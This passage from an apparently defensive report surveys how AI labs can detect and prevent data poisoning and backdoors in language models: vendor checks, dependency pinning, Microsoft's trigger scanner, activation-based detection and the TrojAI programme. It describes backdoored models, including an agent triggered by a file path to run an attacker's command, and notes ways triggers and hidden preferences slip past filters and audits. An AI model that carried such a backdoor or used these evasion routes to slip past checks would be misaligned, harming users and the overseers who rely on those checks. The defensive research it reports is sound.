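If the lab recognises one bad document, that document may contain the trigger phrase. The lab can then search the whole collection for the phrase and probably find most of the other bad documents.

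Sampling is much more practical for purchased data. In Boisvert and colleagues' customer-service experiment, 100 poisoned examples among about 4,100 were enough for a reliable attack. A lab that read 120 examples at random would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one poisoned example. Even at five minutes each, this would take only ten hours. But the automatic guardrails in that experiment missed nearly all the poisoned examples, and a human reader might also see nothing wrong with an agent calling an outside server.

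### Checks on suppliers

A lab can check a data vendor's work, limit what the vendor's staff can reach, or write requirements into the contract.

| Check | What it can catch or prevent | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Strangers editing a manual; one worker copying a whole project | Misuse by people who need the access for their work | Slower work and more administration |
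| Planted test items with known answers | Workers who guess or paste in poor answers | An attacker who answers ordinary items correctly | Paying for answers the lab already has |
| Duplicate labelling | Differences between careless workers | An altered manual, or one team doing both copies | Double pay for each item checked |
| Contract terms, such as a ban on shared accounts | Practices that an audit can uncover | Anything the lab never audits | Audits, and possibly higher prices |
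| Prompt notice of incidents | Continued use of stolen credentials or altered data | Break-ins the vendor hasn't noticed | More monitoring by the vendor |

Planted test items are good at finding careless workers. A worker whose pasted answers fail 30% of the time has less than a one in a thousand chance of passing 20 test items in a row. A hostile worker who corrupts one answer in 100 has only an 18% chance of failing at least one of the 20. If the worker changes answers only when a trigger appears, and no test item contains that trigger, the test items won't detect the tampering.

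Sending some items to two vendors would partly fix the weakness in duplicate labelling, because workers at separate companies are less likely to be on the same team or work from the same altered instructions. Doing this for 10% of items would add about 10% to the lab's labelling bill, plus the cost of dealing with a second supplier.

Banerjee and Aarne apply the idea of planted items to the lab's own data filters. Staff would add known malicious documents and check whether the filters remove them. If a filter stops catching documents it used to catch, someone may have weakened it. The lab must then take out the planted documents before training, and staff learn little from the test about kinds of poison nobody has thought of.

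A requirement to report incidents quickly is cheap, but even a 24-hour deadline might have been too slow in the Fireworks AI breach, where the intruder read Uber's files only a day after Fireworks discovered the misuse.

The effect of supplier checks on data quality is hard to quantify because audits such as Rajan's measure the faults that get through, not how much a vendor improves once the lab starts checking. A lab could measure that improvement by randomly choosing some vendors to check more often and comparing their error rates with those of the other vendors.

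A vendor that does careful work also has trouble proving it. Banerjee and Aarne call for research into records that would let a buyer trace each example from the worker to the training set. Such records would expose changes made along the way, but not a backdoor that the worker planted in the original example, because the record would still be accurate.

### Checks on software

Pinning means telling a build system to use one exact version of a library instead of the newest one. LiteLLM's build system didn't pin Trivy. Pinning by version label would not have been enough for projects that used Trivy's companion tool, because the attackers moved nearly all the tool's version labels to their own code. A project that pinned the tool by its hash would have kept the genuine copy.

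Pinning protects a lab only if the pinned version was clean. It also delays security fixes, so somebody has to keep reviewing and approving updates.

A simple alternative is to wait a short time before installing new releases. The malicious versions of LiteLLM and Telnyx were available for only a few hours, so a company that waited a day would have avoided both. This works partly because other people install new releases immediately and report problems. If everyone waited, discovery would depend more on the companies that scan new packages for malware. Waiting also doesn't help against an attacker whose code does nothing suspicious for months.

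In a signed build, the system that turns source code into a package adds a digital signature, which users can check before installing the package. If users had required proof that LiteLLM's packages came from its public source code, they could have rejected the versions that attackers uploaded directly. But signatures didn't help in the attack on Red Hat's packages, because the intruders had taken over the publishing system.

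A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program. After a warning like LiteLLM's, a company with an accurate list can find out in minutes whether it used the bad version, though the list doesn't stop an attack. A list for an AI system also needs to cover datasets, base models, adapters and any models that filtered or graded the training data.

Two widely used formats for these lists already support such entries. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, added machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added sections for AI and datasets in 2024. A standard format lets different companies' tools read the same list, but it doesn't ensure that the list is accurate or complete. An entry can also identify a grading model that a lab borrowed without showing that someone had trained that model to favour certain answers.

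### How Microsoft's scanner works

The finished model is the last place to look for a backdoor before release. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft researchers built to find backdoors at this stage. It needs the model's files, but not the trigger or the training data. It works in four steps.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it write whatever comes next, using 510 different settings. Models often repeat pieces of their training data when prompted like this, and backdoored models repeated poisoned examples especially often.
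2. It searches the 510 outputs for strings of text that keep recurring, with a technique that biologists use to find patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts those strings into short pieces and puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. A piece scores well if the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, if the model's output becomes unusually predictable, and if that output differs from the normal answer. The scanner keeps the ten best pieces.
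4. It tests whether any of the ten greatly changes the model's behaviour. For example, if one piece makes the model give nearly the same answer to 24 unrelated questions, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The third step doesn't have to recover the whole trigger, because parts of it often activate the backdoor. In one small model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of the 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed hateful sentence after a trigger, and five of the six that wrote insecure code after one. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still flag none of the 13 about a quarter of the time.

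The test was also easier than a real search because half the examples used to plant the backdoors were poisoned, which gave the models ample opportunity to memorise them. By comparison, 250 web documents are a tiny part of a pretraining set. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) backdoored a model by putting the trigger in roughly 5% of the training examples, then looked for memorised examples and found only weak evidence of them.

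The last step also requires some idea of what to measure. To find the insecure-code backdoors, the scanner used a separate program that counts security faults. Someone looking for a model that quietly favours one politician would need a different measure. Microsoft says the scanner works best on triggers that produce a fixed response and recommends using it as one defence among several.

### Other ways to examine a model

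Haselhorst and colleagues' own method compares the suspect model with a copy. To make the copy, they train a public model, which they assume is clean, to match the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. Those prompts don't include the trigger, so the copy never learns the hidden behaviour. They then run both models on a wider set of prompts and look for the ones where the internal activity still differs.

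They ranked 518 groups of prompts this way and scored the ranking, with 1 meaning that the groups closest to the backdoor all came first. The ranking scored 0.78 for a backdoor triggered by gushing about Harry Potter, compared with 0.18 for a random order. It scored 0.40 for a backdoor with a fixed, meaningless trigger, compared with 0.17 for a random order. The method can help a person work out what the trigger might be, but only if the test prompts include something close to it. The researchers deliberately included a few such groups because they would expect any large collection to contain them.

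Outsiders who can't get the model's files have fewer options. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) tested coding models only by sending them prompts. Its tool adds one possible next word after another to unfinished programs and checks whether the model keeps producing the same insecure structure. The tool was right for more than 97% of 117 models, but the user must first name the types of security fault to look for.

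A defender who knows what bad behaviour a backdoor causes may still be unable to find its trigger, the situation that sets it off. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out the trigger from the known behaviour. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

It may be easier to catch a backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which simple tests of a model's internal activity almost perfectly separated normal behaviour from the moments before a backdoor took effect. These tests didn't need the trigger. They might not work on a different kind of model, or on a backdoor trained to evade them.

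### What the TrojAI programme concluded

TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence agencies' research body, IARPA, began work in 2020 on finding hidden backdoors in AI models. It concentrated on finished models because many organisations get them from someone else and can't see the training data. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main methods.

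Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works well on small models when known clean and backdoored models are available for comparison, but the signs are harder to detect in large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the bad behaviour. It did best in the programme's competitions, especially on larger models, but takes much more computing.

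Detectors often learned the peculiarities of the models they were developed on and did worse on others. One that worked on image models needed a lot of changes to work on language models. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from the same team.

Detectors also had trouble with clean models. A model might learn to recognise cows partly by the grass behind them, and a detector can mistake that shortcut for a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural Trojans". An attacker could exploit one without touching the training data, so a detector that flags it has found a real weakness but not evidence of tampering.

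The programme didn't find a reliable way to remove backdoors. Repairs could make a backdoor work less often, but nobody could be certain it was gone. A lab that finds one may therefore have to return to an earlier copy of the model, and it needs good records to know which copy came before the tampering.

Reese and colleagues are most pessimistic about large language models, which they say make traditional detection methods obsolete and too expensive to run. The programme did little work on models with more than 7 billion parameters. Microsoft's results, published less than two weeks after the report, suggest that this view is too pessimistic for simple backdoors, since the scanner doesn't search every possible input. The results give little reason to revise it for backdoors with flexible triggers or for the largest commercial models.

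### Whether to move effort upstream

Banerjee and Aarne think that questioning a finished model is unlikely to reveal even a basic backdoor, and that examining its weights helps but is expensive and open to evasion. They therefore argue that it is better to work upstream and keep an attacker from changing the data or weights in the first place. They consider every kind of protection underdeveloped, though, and ask for more investment in all of them, including testing.

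Forethought compares three levels of security. At the lowest, a company only audits its trained models. At the middle, it also makes sure that nobody can swap a released model for another. At the highest, it also keeps a tamper-proof record of all its training data. It can filter the data before training and use the record to guide its audits afterwards. Forethought expects the middle level to be inadequate once AI systems can do AI research as well as human experts.

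It expressed less concern about the present and said auditors could probably catch a secret loyalty in today's models just by questioning them. Lamerton and Roger's experiments suggest otherwise, at least for narrow loyalties, because questioning rarely worked even when the auditor knew which politician to ask about.

The case for good records is stronger because a lab can't recreate a record it never kept, whereas it can run better tests on a model years later if it saves the weights. Tests and records are also more useful together. If testers notice that a model writes insecure code in certain projects, staff can search the stored data for examples that might have taught it to, which is easier than searching for every possible kind of poison.

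The case for testing and monitoring the finished model is that doing so can reveal a fault whatever its origin, whether a hostile vendor, a careless annotator or a mistake in a training script. Upstream, each source needs its own check, and a lab can easily forget a supplier or fail to imagine a method of attack.

A weak test that covers every way of tampering with a model can be worth having alongside stronger checks that cover only some. In an invented example, there are ten ways to tamper with a model, and a lab has upstream checks on eight of them, each catching 80% of attempts. Its test of the finished model catches 40%, whichever way the attacker chose. If attackers choose at random, the upstream checks catch 64% of attempts and the final test raises this to 78%. If attackers move to the two unguarded routes, the upstream checks catch nothing and the final test still catches 40%, though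 a hidden backdoor could push that figure close to zero.

In Hu and colleagues' backdoor, a company's file path made an agent run an attacker's command. Either kind of check can miss such a backdoor. A release test that never included the path would almost certainly have passed the poisoned models. Someone who found the poisoned text in the training data would have had a much better chance of catching the backdoor, because the text stated the link between the path and the command.

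Suppose an insider plants the same backdoor by secretly training a copy of the finished model and replacing the original with it. Every hash and source record for the official training data would still be correct, and reading the data would reveal nothing. Comparing the running model's hash with that of the approved model would expose the swap. If nobody made that comparison, the lab would have to rely on a scanner or on noticing the command when the agent tried to run it.

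Some attacks might get past both data filters and audits of the trained model. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) planted a hidden preference in a model through its training data, and filters flagged less than 6% of that data. Audits of the trained model did worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

For such cases, Banerjee and Aarne recommend that the lab run a model as though it might be compromised, by giving it narrow tasks, isolating it, and monitoring what it does. An agent that can't reach outside servers can't download an attacker's program, even if the backdoor works perfectly. But it also can't do legitimate work that needs the internet, and July's incidents at OpenAI showed how hard it is to maintain that kind of isolation.
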